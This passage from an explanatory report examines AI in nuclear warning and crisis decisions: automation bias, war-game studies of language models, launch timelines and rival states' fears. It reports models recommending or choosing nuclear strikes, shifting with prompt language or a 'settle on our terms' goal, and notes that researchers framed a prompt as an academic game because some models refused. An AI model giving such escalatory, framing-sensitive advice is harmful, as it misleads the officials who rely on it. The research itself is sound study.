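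Simulators can maintain some of these skills, but Hawley notes that extreme situations are the hardest to train for. Patriot operators also didn't stay in hands-on jobs long enough to become truly proficient. A warning centre could keep its crews in practice by having them assess some routine launches without the software, although this would use up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

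### Remedies and their results

Training has the most evidence behind it, but the results are mixed. In Skitka's second experiment, students who learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, against 3.84 for students with ordinary training. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor putting the word "Verify" on the screen produced a clear improvement. None of these measures reduced omission errors. A plausible reason is that when the machine misses an event, it gives the person no instruction to check.

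Seeing the machine fail may reduce people's reliance on it more than hearing about its failures. In Tao's experiment, seeing one earlier failure brought the launch rate back to about the level of the group with no AI. But Tao didn't test whether those participants would also reject a correct warning or a correct all-clear. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green cite research showing that after seeing a mistake, people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person. Exercises should therefore include cases in which the software is right and the officer's first impression is wrong, and instructors should score both accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one.

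Even realistic training has limits. The Army added incidents like the 2003 shootdowns to Patriot training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

Showing the machine's uncertainty is another common proposal. The cadets responded sensibly to information about testing, but that information described the adviser in general and didn't include a score for each case. Tao's supposed AI gave a figure of 67%, and nearly a third of the participants who had found it reliable still launched. It also recommended a strike, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number from that of the recommendation. Kahn and colleagues also cite research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations of an AI's answer can increase misplaced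 trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Officers could instead be required to record a judgement before seeing the software's answer. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) mentions "cognitive forcing functions", interface features that prompt people to think before they rely on an AI. In both aircraft-identification studies, participants answered first and still switched to wrong answers. But neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they don't show how much the order helped. The method suits a sensor crew, who can judge a raw track for themselves, better than it suits a president, because nearly everything a president hears is already somebody's assessment. Committing to an answer may also make people defend it, so an officer who has recorded "attack" might be slower to accept a correct all-clear.

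The software could also present the best innocent explanation it can find for an alarm, but none of these experiments tested this. In Pogrebna and Paul's workshop, AI inputs sometimes exposed hidden assumptions and led people to consider more alternatives, but participants also tended to dismiss the AI when it contradicted them.

A program that had to object to every alarm would also object when the attack was real, and crews would soon learn to ignore it. It should therefore object only when it has found an innocent explanation, and cite evidence that a person could confirm within a minute, such as a shipping notice closing that stretch of sea. An officer can act on a notice without trusting the program, but acting on a lower threat score would require as much trust as acting on the alarm.

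## Language models as advisers in a nuclear crisis

An intelligence summary covers what has happened. In a crisis, officials also want to know what the rival will do next, what responses they have and which one is best. A language model will answer all of these questions, but its answers would be harder to check than a summary, which officers can compare with the reports behind it. They can't check a prediction until the rival acts.

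*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A language model is more likely to influence those decisions earlier, through planners and intelligence analysts who consult it in the days or weeks before an alarm. Its answer might reach the president as one option on a list, with nothing to show where it came from. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that even AI used outside nuclear command may create false confidence in the information that shapes leaders' decisions.

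### How a model produces advice

A planner would give the model instructions about its role, a set of reports and a question, such as how a rival would react if American bombers moved closer to its border. The model writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time, using patterns from its training to calculate how likely each possible next piece is. It usually picks with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. The model can do all this without a tested theory of how the rival's leaders behave, so a fluent prediction may rest on little more than how people have written about similar crises.

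Much of the writing on nuclear strategy is about threats. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic works cover threat, commitment and resolve, while few authors have written about tolerating defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on rivals believing it. When officials doubt their own threats in private meetings, they rarely leave text that a model could learn from. This is a plausible reason for models to favour escalation. Outsiders can't test it directly because developers don't disclose their training data, but they can check whether a model's answers change with its instructions or the wording of a question.

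### War games from 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), five off-the-shelf models played the leaders of invented countries. They could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare.

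A game played only by models can't show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. The models and experts agreed on about half of the actions. They differed systematically on the rest, and the models could be more aggressive.

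The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether they wrote out a discussion among the players or only stated what a team would do. The written discussions contained little real interaction, and the models did not reflect the players' backgrounds and preferences. A planner who asked a model to imagine a debate among a rival's generals could therefore get several speakers with much the same opinion. Much newer models have replaced those in both studies, but few later studies have repeated the comparison with experts.

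### What "95%" meant in the King's College games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games. On every turn both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Before choosing, a model had to assess the situation and predict its opponent's move. It then announced an intention, which it didn't have to follow.

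Payne grouped the nuclear options by level:

| Level reached | Lowest action that counted | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | Announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" | Every game; both sides in 95% |
| Tactical use | A nuclear strike on a military target | 95% of games |
| Strategic threat | Targeting major cities and demanding surrender | 76% of games |
| All-out nuclear war | An attack on the capital and population centres | Three times, once by choice |

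The same percentage therefore describes two very different things, and press reports confused them. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* first reported that the models had launched nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, then used the same figure for signalling. It also gave GPT-5.2's rate for tactical strikes as 79%, which was Gemini's rate, instead of 64%.

The figure for tactical use is probably too high. It covers every action at or above the level of a limited strike, and two of the options above that level are only threats against cities. Payne mentions three such threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If they came from three separate games with no nuclear use, the number of games with a strike would fall from 20 to 17 out of 21. The game also included accidents, which pushed 5% to 15% of nuclear-level actions one to three steps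 higher than the model had chosen, so some of the remaining strikes may not have been deliberate.

Accidents had the most effect on whether models reached all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated the lower option it had chosen. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war, and Claude never reached it.

Counting whole games also makes escalation look more frequent than counting decisions. The games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices counting both sides. If each choice had the same independent chance of reaching the tactical level, a 9% chance would lead 95% of games to reach it at least once. The choices weren't independent, so the real rate per choice may differ, but a leader who asks a model one question faces the risk from only one answer.

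The rules and instructions encouraged escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful it was, and a big enough lead won the game. In one scenario, the player was warned that backing down would look like weakness and drive away its allies. In another, whichever side held more territory after 15 turns won everything. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, though in 45 choices, about 7%, models returned their forces to their positions before the crisis.

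In the scenario most like a nuclear alarm, the models read that intelligence agencies had reported "with high confidence" that the enemy was in the final stages of preparing a massive first strike. They also read that the side to strike first would probably survive. In one such game, Gemini chose all-out war on the fourth turn. In another, Claude began by pulling its forces back. It noted that confidence in the intelligence was listed elsewhere in its briefing as only moderate, with significant gaps, and that acting on flawed intelligence could start the war it was trying to prevent. Petrov had much the same doubts in 1983. A planner might hope a good adviser would raise such doubts, but in these games that depended on the model.

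Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's play. It crossed the tactical level in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of those with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the games can't fully separate the effects of time and story. The result still matters for nuclear warning, where every alarm has a deadline. A model that passed its tests without time limits might give very different advice when told that missiles will land in 20 minutes.

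### Newer tests with different questions

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the AI company Scale AI, asked models for single decisions instead of running a game. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied which country the model advised, and asked each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

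No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. These rates look much lower than Payne's partly because they are percentages of answers rather than games, and partly because the models had no territory to win.

Models often gave conflicting answers when asked the same question repeatedly. All five of a model's answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% they included both nuclear and non-nuclear advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, with full agreement on 72% of questions, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Asking a model the same question several times would therefore be useful for checking whether its advice is stable, but would not show whether the advice is good.

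The models' advice also varied by country. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this isn't necessarily bias, because countries have different doctrines. Some answers on China, for instance, cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But a planner who used the same models to predict what North Korea would do might get a more warlike forecast without being able to see why.

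Small changes in instructions can matter even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told nine models that they were advising the only side with nuclear weapons in the last round of an invented contest. Launching guaranteed victory without retaliation, and the prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics. When their side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 English runs and in no Japanese runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of English runs, 13% of Japanese runs, and 100% of French and Portuguese runs. Five of the other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

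Touchent then took a prompt that was already in English and added an instruction to do all the analysis in English. Claude's launch rate rose from 40% to 93%, although nothing about the crisis had changed. When the instruction was to reason in Japanese and the question stayed in English, the rate was 37%. Planners could easily add such an instruction for a harmless reason, such as making the reasoning easier to read.

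The player's goal may also matter. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe games they ran at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, in which language models played two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The states avoided war when the models set their own aims, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. The researchers ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote moves freely instead of picking from a menu, so they can't be sure what caused the difference from Payne's results.

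Instructions can also reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, added two simple, non-technical measures to an earlier study's war game and cut escalation substantially.

### Whether these games resemble real advice

A common objection is that these studies put the model in a role no government would give it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely ever to let machines decide on a launch, partly because there is so little data to train them on. Payne agrees. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), though he added that models already advise human strategists. The games can't show how often AI would cause a nuclear war because they leave out the human commander,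 who might reject a reckless suggestion or accept it out of automation bias.

Models may also be playing the role they were given. In Touchent's prompt, the leadership expected the adviser to win. The prompt also described the task as an academic game, because some models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, and models that launched may have treated it as a game.

This objection is a strong answer to headlines about bloodthirsty AI, but it is less reassuring about real use. Planners also give their advisers goals, and "resolve the dispute on our terms" is an ordinary goal for a government. If that instruction alone can turn restraint into nuclear strikes, a staff officer could change a model's advice on nuclear weapons without intending to. The models' sensitivity to wording makes it hard to say that they have a fixed tendency to escalate, but it also makes any single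 piece of their advice unreliable.

Asking a language model the same question again doesn't provide a second opinion, either. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. A language model also might not catch another program's mistake. In a second experiment, two language models replaced the human participants in the simulated North Korean crisis described earlier. Like the people, they launched more than three times as often after the supposed AI had been reliable as without it.

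### The case for using models in planning

Peters, who works on national security at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, opposes reducing the human role in launch decisions. But he argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that the Pentagon should use language models to understand the sequences of moves through which a crisis could become a nuclear war.

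A planning staff might, for example, ask for twenty ways in which a rival could respond to a naval blockade. Most answers would be obvious and some silly, but one might be a reaction that nobody in the room had considered, which the staff could then study for weeks. The model doesn't have to be right about which response is likely, and a bad suggestion takes up only the time needed to reject it. The variation between runs that Jensen and colleagues found is even an advantage here, because it gives the staff more possibilities to examine.

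*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes using a language model to examine a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider conflict in 2035. Its author gives the model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, and says the goal is exploration, not prediction.

Panda and Reddie think that war games played between language models reveal little about how people would behave in a nuclear war, because the purpose of a war game is to study human judgement. But they would use the models to write scenarios, help human players think through an adversary's responses and find patterns in hundreds of pages of notes from the games. The international relations scholars Holmes and Wheeler go further, arguing that a machine's unemotional analysis could help leaders understand the other side's view of a crisis and find ways to show restraint.

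### Forecasting skill and events without a record

The best evidence that AI can predict real events comes from forecasting contests. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a comparison by Metaculus, a forecasting website, on questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best AI programs by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points a year before that.

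This kind of skill would help with many questions in a crisis, such as whether a rival will extend an exercise, recall an ambassador or test a missile within the month. Developers can check and correct a program's forecasts on these questions, but they can't do so for its forecasts of a nuclear attack, just as they can't for the confidence scores on alerts.

A forecast of an unprecedented event often relies on forecasts of ordinary ones, which can make it seem better founded than it is. Suppose a program with an excellent record gives a 40% chance that a rival will move its mobile missile launchers out of their bases this week. To calculate the chance of an attack, the program must also estimate how often such a move would lead to one. The chance of an attack is 0.4% if the answer is one time in 100, but 0.004% if it is one time in 10,000. The program's record supports only the 40% estimate,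 but a commander who sees just the final figure may trust the whole calculation.

A model can also rely too heavily on history. In Napoleonic war games, League and Dawson found that France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They suspect that the model was reciting history instead of reasoning. In a nuclear crisis, a model might likewise predict that a rival would back down because the Soviet Union did in 1962, even if the rival's situation were very different.

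Human experts have no record of predicting nuclear attacks either, so lacking one is not a fair reason to reject a model. But an expert can explain which parts of a judgement rest on experience and which are guesses, and colleagues who know the expert can decide how much weight to give the judgement. A model's explanation of its forecast is as hard to trust as its explanation of a summary.

### When a scenario passes for a forecast

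Planners have traditionally kept forecasting separate from strategic foresight. Forecasting uses data about similar events to estimate how likely an event is. Strategic foresight imagines surprising futures so that people can prepare for them, without claiming that any is likely. A language model writes forecasts and imagined scenarios in the same confident prose, and some scholars argue that leaders under pressure could mistake a scenario for a forecast.

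A commander could easily mistake how often a language model gives an answer for the probability of an event. Suppose a planner asks a model for ten ways a crisis might develop and six end in a nuclear strike. The commander might conclude that there is a 60% chance of nuclear war. But the six could reflect the planner's request for dangerous possibilities, or training text full of threats, and the number would probably change if somebody reworded the question. Similarly, the 22% rate of nuclear threats in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark describes the model's answers, not the chance that a country would make such a threat.

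These critics fear three effects on a crisis. Repeated scenarios of nuclear war could make it seem normal, so that planners treat an extreme step as one more option. A detailed story about a rival's plan could make an ambiguous action look hostile. If the rival in the story disperses its submarines before attacking, planners could mistake an ordinary departure from port for the first sign of an attack. Finally, both sides could act on their own scenarios. One country might raise its alert level because its software describes an attack, and the other country's software might classify the alert as preparation for war. Each reaction would then appear to confirm the prediction that caused it.

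Invented crises and research on overconfidence support this argument about how people might behave, but the effect has not been measured. Some evidence suggests that leaders are warier of AI advice than the argument assumes. In a 2024 war game about Taiwan hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, leaders delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. That caution would help in a crisis that lasts for weeks, but it would use up scarce minutes during a missile alarm.

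Scenarios also add to what a leader has to read. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis. A staff that asks for twenty scenarios has twenty more documents to read, none of which contains a new fact about what the rival is doing. Planners could at least ask for as many scenarios that end peacefully as end in war, which would make it harder to mistake the number that end in war for a probability.

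## Whether faster processing gives leaders more time, and how rivals react

Reading AI advice carefully takes a leader time, but supporters expect AI to save time earlier in the process. The time it could save depends on how long each step of a suspected attack takes. A long-range missile fired from land would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast in about 15, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*.

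### Where the minutes go

Blair's 2019 timeline covers a Russian attack with land-based missiles. Blair did not discuss AI, so the table's last column is only a rough judgement.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | What software could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Satellites detect the missiles' plumes | Almost nothing |
| 1–4 | Warning teams check the data and report their confidence | Perhaps half |
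| 4–9 | Officers contact the president and dial advisers | The dialling, but not the wait for people to answer |
| 9–10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president | Little |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates, and radars detect the missiles by minute 15 | Nothing |
| 17–20 | The president proves his or her identity, and the Pentagon sends the order | Perhaps a minute |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order and unlock the missiles | Little |
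| 22–27 | The silo missiles launch | Nothing |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land | Nothing |

Warning satellites already send their data instantly, so the five-second processing limit in the Pentagon's 2026 software request would barely shorten the 16 minutes between detection and decision. People spend nearly all of that time checking, telephoning, briefing and thinking.

Software could still save some time. If it halved the three minutes of assessment and the two minutes of preparing and sending the order, the president would have nine and a half minutes to deliberate instead of seven. But crews spend part of the assessment comparing the warning with the sensors, and such comparisons exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The extra time is worth having only if software speeds up these checks and crews don't skip them.

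Reaching people takes longer than any other step before the briefing. Blair notes that the Pentagon's war room may first ask the defense secretary for approval to notify the president, while STRATCOM's commander may call the president directly, even on a mobile phone. Deciding in advance who calls whom might save more time than any software.

No program can make the radars detect the missiles sooner, because the missiles must first come into range. If faster staff work led a president to decide at minute 8, the only evidence would be from satellites. The saved minutes improve the decision only if the president uses them to wait for the radars or to ask more questions.

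A submarine attack would leave much less time. In Blair's sequence, the first silo missiles leave about five minutes after the president's decision and the last about ten minutes after. A 1975 study published by the National Security Archive (2019) gives a similar figure, about seven minutes from the decision until the missiles reach high altitude. If submarine missiles could hit the silos in 15 minutes, the president would have to decide by minute 10, when the briefing ends, to launch even the first American missiles in time. The president would have no time to think except the two and a half minutes that software might save.

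### Warning before a launch

Software could give leaders much more time by warning them before a rival launches any missile. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) examined for Congress how to give a president longer to decide. One of its main recommendations is better pre-tactical warning, or spotting signs that a rival is preparing to use nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, watch teams tracked the routine behaviour of Soviet nuclear forces every day, so they could notice anything unusual. Chambers and colleagues write that this habit has faded.

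AI could help re-establish what normal activity looks like and compare each day's images and reports with it. If it flagged an unusual movement of missiles six hours before a possible launch, aides could find the president, gather the advisers and go through the options in advance, which would remove most of the five minutes of telephoning. Most such warnings would be false, because preparations for a nuclear attack are so rare. But a false alarm would take up only an evening for a few officials, provided nobody put the nuclear forces on higher alert because of it.

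Better detection would also help against weapons that current sensors miss. Blair expects stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the American coast to go undetected throughout their flight. Software that found their faint tracks would give leaders several minutes of warning instead of none.

Horowitz and colleagues also expect well-designed automation to give leaders more time in a crisis. Lin is more guarded, writing that AI could resolve conflicting signals faster but could also produce false signs of attack. If a false sign set off an emergency, faster processing in the later steps would give the president a little longer to discover the mistake, but AI would also have caused the emergency.

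Leaders lose some time for reasons that have little to do with data. Chambers and colleagues found that most of the senior officials who would advise the president had hardly any experience with the procedure. The president would probably hear the assessment over a voice or video call, without the visual aids that officials use for hurricanes. By 2019, the Air Force was developing a display tool. Chambers and colleagues see relieving time pressure as a way to improve decisions, and they count preparing advisers among the most important improvements.

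### When leaders don't get to keep the time

Critics think leaders may lose the minutes that software saves. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025), from the Swedish research institute SIPRI, makes this argument mainly about AI outside nuclear systems. If software lets one side detect, plan and strike faster, officials on both sides face pressure to react faster and become more likely to misread each other or overreact.

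The SIPRI paper describes a mechanism but does not measure it. The 2026 air campaign against Iran, in which AI greatly sped up the preparation of target lists, offers some evidence. Public accounts describe a faster campaign rather than staff using the saved hours to check each target. Similarly, a president who knows that the software has finished its assessment might expect an immediate answer from the officers, and the officers might expect one from the president.

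In a missile alarm, unlike in an air campaign, the missile's flight time fixes the deadline, so the minutes saved by faster assessment go to the president unless someone decides to act earlier. The supporters' argument is therefore strongest for a suspected attack that is already in flight.

The critics have the stronger case in a conventional war between nuclear powers, where missile flight time doesn't fix the deadline for a decision and each side's speed helps determine how long the other can wait. If one country can find and strike command posts within ten minutes, its rival can't safely spend an hour deciding whether the strikes are a prelude to a nuclear attack. Chambers and colleagues consider a bad decision during such a war a greater risk than a massive launch when there is no threat. They worry that leaders will misjudge the purpose of a limited nuclear strike or how the enemy will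 respond to one.

### Launch on warning

The 30-minute deadline exists because of launch on warning, the option to fire missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. Officials often call the American version "launch under attack". According to the National Security Archive, a 1968 Strategic Air Command history described firing on warning as the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at American silos. The Carter and Reagan administrations later wrote the option into the war plans, despite criticism from some officials.

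NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, points out that nobody can reverse a launch order if the alarm later proves false.

SIPRI treats launch on warning as one of the conditions that make faster software dangerous. Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to fire within minutes. France has no launch-on-warning policy, and China and India have typically stored their warheads away from their launchers in peacetime. A country that needs hours to launch can use that time to discover a software error.

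If the US no longer needed to launch its silo missiles quickly, leaders would gain more time than any software in the table would save. A president who could wait at minute 17 would have at least ten more minutes before the first warheads were due, and could then learn whether any had landed. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* argues for waiting, noting that most deployed US nuclear weapons are on submarines at sea, which such an attack could not destroy. In Blair's sequence, the submarines don't begin firing until minute 35 at the earliest, after the first Russian warheads have landed. Lin notes that getting rid of silo missiles would remove the pressure to fire them on a mistaken warning, but takes no position on whether to do it.

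Chambers and colleagues want to keep the option of a prompt launch because a Russian planner who can't be sure of catching American missiles in their silos has less reason to attempt a disarming strike. They also judge the chance of a mass launch on a false alarm extremely low, because officers identified every past false alarm before a president had to decide. This is only partly reassuring, since the record of such alarms is short.

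To wait, a president must also be able to send an order after an attack. The Arms Control Association describes American nuclear command and communications as acutely vulnerable. A president who expected to lose contact with the submarines would still feel pressure to decide quickly, even if the submarines were safe at sea. Spending on communications that survive an attack could therefore give a president more time than spending on faster analysis.

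### How a clearer picture looks to a rival

Surveillance that would give Washington hours of warning could also locate targets for a strike. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program to Find Hidden Nuclear Missiles* describes a research effort to use AI to anticipate launches and to track and target mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. A satellite that detects only the heat of a launch is less threatening because it can't find a truck hidden in a tunnel. The CSIS study of situational awareness warned that rivals may mistake surveillance for preparations to attack, and this program would serve both purposes.

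China has particular reason to worry because its strategy depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, and its arsenal is smaller than the American or Russian one. It has about 620 warheads, according to an estimate cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. The United States and Russia each have about 1,800 deployed and more in storage.

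Stanciuc's article summarises a New York Times review of 23 November 2026, for which Chris Buckley examined more than 100 recent Chinese studies and interviewed experts and former American officials. Many of the Chinese researchers fear that AI would help the United States detect, track and strike Chinese missiles. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI and other technologies could cut the American nuclear decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

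That estimate is a projection about what the United States might do, and 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese news report on the review, calls it a hypothetical scenario. It is also hard to reconcile with the timeline of an American response to an attack. A process that ended 90 seconds after satellites first detected the missiles would finish more than seven minutes before radars could detect them. Officers would have to reach the president almost immediately, leaving no time to consult advisers.

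The figure makes more sense for a first strike, where leaders could have deliberated for days before the software found a target. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the Times that China fears the United States could attack as soon as any weapon left its hiding place or began to move. If so, the Chinese researchers are worried about how quickly the United States could attack after a sighting, and assurances that false alarms would be handled carefully would do little to calm them.

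Chinese planners must prepare for what American software might do without being able to inspect it. According to 聯合新聞網, China's missile force closely follows STRATCOM, which has said that it wants AI to improve its decisions. A rival therefore also learns what to fear from statements that officers make to win support at home. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* reports that Philip Reiner, an American security analyst, thinks AI could change the information leaders rely on even while people still make the final decision. Promising human control doesn't address that risk.

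These fears are older than the current AI systems. An analysis by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, cites Chinese scholars who wrote in 2018 and 2019 that precise conventional weapons and better detection could threaten China's nuclear forces. China also began expanding its arsenal about a decade ago, so AI can't have started the expansion, though it could strengthen the case for continuing. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) reports that the fear could make China less willing to accept limits on its arsenal.

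APLN's *China and AI-Military Integration* describes Chinese analysts who see AI as a historic chance to overtake other armed forces, as well as a threat. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, reports that Xi Jinping has made integrating AI into military operations a top priority. The most ambitious goal is to match or exceed the US military by mid-century. China would therefore have reasons to adopt military AI even if the United States held back.

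### Whether AI can find the missiles

La Nouvelle Tribune points out that the Times review reports fears and projections and does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones.

Horowitz and colleagues explain that to destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker must keep track of it until a weapon arrives. If the launcher travels at 60 kilometres an hour, the attacker takes 15 minutes to decide, and a submarine's missile takes another 15 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be 30 kilometres away. If the attacker decided in 90 seconds, the launcher could still be more than 16 kilometres away, probably out of reach of a single warhead. The attacker would need sensors that followed the launcher all the way and a weapon that could change course.

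AI might help most with the search itself, by scanning satellite images and radar data for vehicles that look like launchers. But that search has the same base-rate problem as missile warning. If software examined a million trucks and mistook one in a thousand for a launcher, it would report about 1,000 false launchers. Even if it also found 100 real launchers, fewer than one report in ten would be correct. Analysts could check each report against other sensors, but the real launchers might move during the checks.

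A disarming strike also has to hit almost everything at nearly the same time. Against a hypothetical force of 100 launchers, an attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each one would leave about ten on average. Even at 99%, the chance of destroying all of them would be only about 37% if the outcomes were independent. The outcomes might not be independent, because a method that works against one launcher could work against most of the others, and a decoy that fools the software once could fool it everywhere.

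Such odds can't reassure Chinese planners much, because they worry about how American capabilities might work together. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, told the Times that China must consider whether the United States might combine AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence in an extreme case. If a first strike left ten launchers, missile defences would have to stop only the few missiles those launchers fired.

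China's submarines are vulnerable for reasons that have little to do with AI. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes China's current missile submarines as far noisier than American and Russian ones. In a crisis, American and allied forces would probably confine them to protected waters, from which even China's newest submarine-launched missile could not reach most of the US mainland. China's bombers are little better, so its mobile missiles are the part of the force that most needs to stay hidden.

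In 2019, Chambers and colleagues saw no credible threat to American missile submarines on patrol. Lin raises the possibility that AI combined with advanced sensors could find them, which might tempt a rival to try a disarming strike. SIPRI expects the main retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to remain able to survive an attack in the near term, but India, North Korea and Pakistan are more exposed because their forces are smaller and less varied.

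### Insecure states and risky automation

Fear of a rival's technology can change a country's behaviour even if the technology doesn't work. Horowitz and colleagues argue that states that doubt their ability to retaliate are the most likely to accept risky automation. A government that expects to lose every missile in a first strike may think a false alarm the smaller risk, which is also the reasoning for a low alarm threshold.

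Such a government might let software raise its forces' alert level automatically, or threaten to automate a launch to deter an attack. It might also put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles that are harder to destroy. SIPRI cites Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate on its own once deployed. Operators could lose control of uncrewed weapons, or hackers could seize them, so weapons meant to survive a first strike could also start a war by accident.

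China's recent behaviour partly supports the argument. China has made progress towards launching on warning, according to a Pentagon report described by The Washington Times (2025). Its satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three to four minutes. This detection time is unrelated to the estimate about American decisions. In 2024, China also fired several long-range missiles in quick succession, as it would need to do in a launch on warning.

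If China completes this change, it will no longer be among the countries with plenty of time to discover a software error. Marshall Billingslea, a former American arms-control envoy, told senators in December 2025 that the posture creates something like a "hair trigger", and that AI without full human control could cause real problems, according to Lokmat Times' *US Senate sounds alarm on China’s nuclear surge, AI war risks* (2025). The danger would increase if, as two Berkeley researchers suspect, China doesn't require two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack.

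But the change doesn't show that American AI caused China to take more risks. Billingslea believes China wants at least as many operational nuclear weapons as the United States, and a country with that aim might build the same forces whatever software its rivals used. China has also responded to its vulnerability in ways that don't require risky automation. *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes continued work on three new missile silo fields and more silos for older missiles. China also test-fired a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026.

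More silos could still put pressure on China to launch quickly. Silos can't move and hide as mobile missiles can, so a government that fears an accurate strike may plan to fire its silo missiles before they are hit. But having more silos also makes it harder for an attacker to destroy the whole force, which should let a government wait longer. The net effect depends on how many missiles China expects to survive, which outsiders don't know.

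Clubic reports that two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that China's own use of AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command. In *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command...* (2026), RAND's Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues find a tension in Chinese military writing between the growing demands war will place on human decision-makers and the wish to keep control at the centre. Software that processes reports for a few senior leaders could seem to offer both speed and central control. Horowitz and colleagues expect a similar temptation in regimes that fear a coup, because automation lets a small group of trusted people control the weapons.

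The argument may be strongest for countries that can't afford China's alternatives. Pakistan and North Korea have small arsenals, and quiet submarines would take them many years and a great deal of money to build. Automated warning software would probably be much cheaper. India and Pakistan are also neighbours, so missiles between them would arrive sooner than those in Blair's timeline. Either government could reasonably decide that it has no time for a human check, even though Washington still does.

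## How adversaries could exploit the AI

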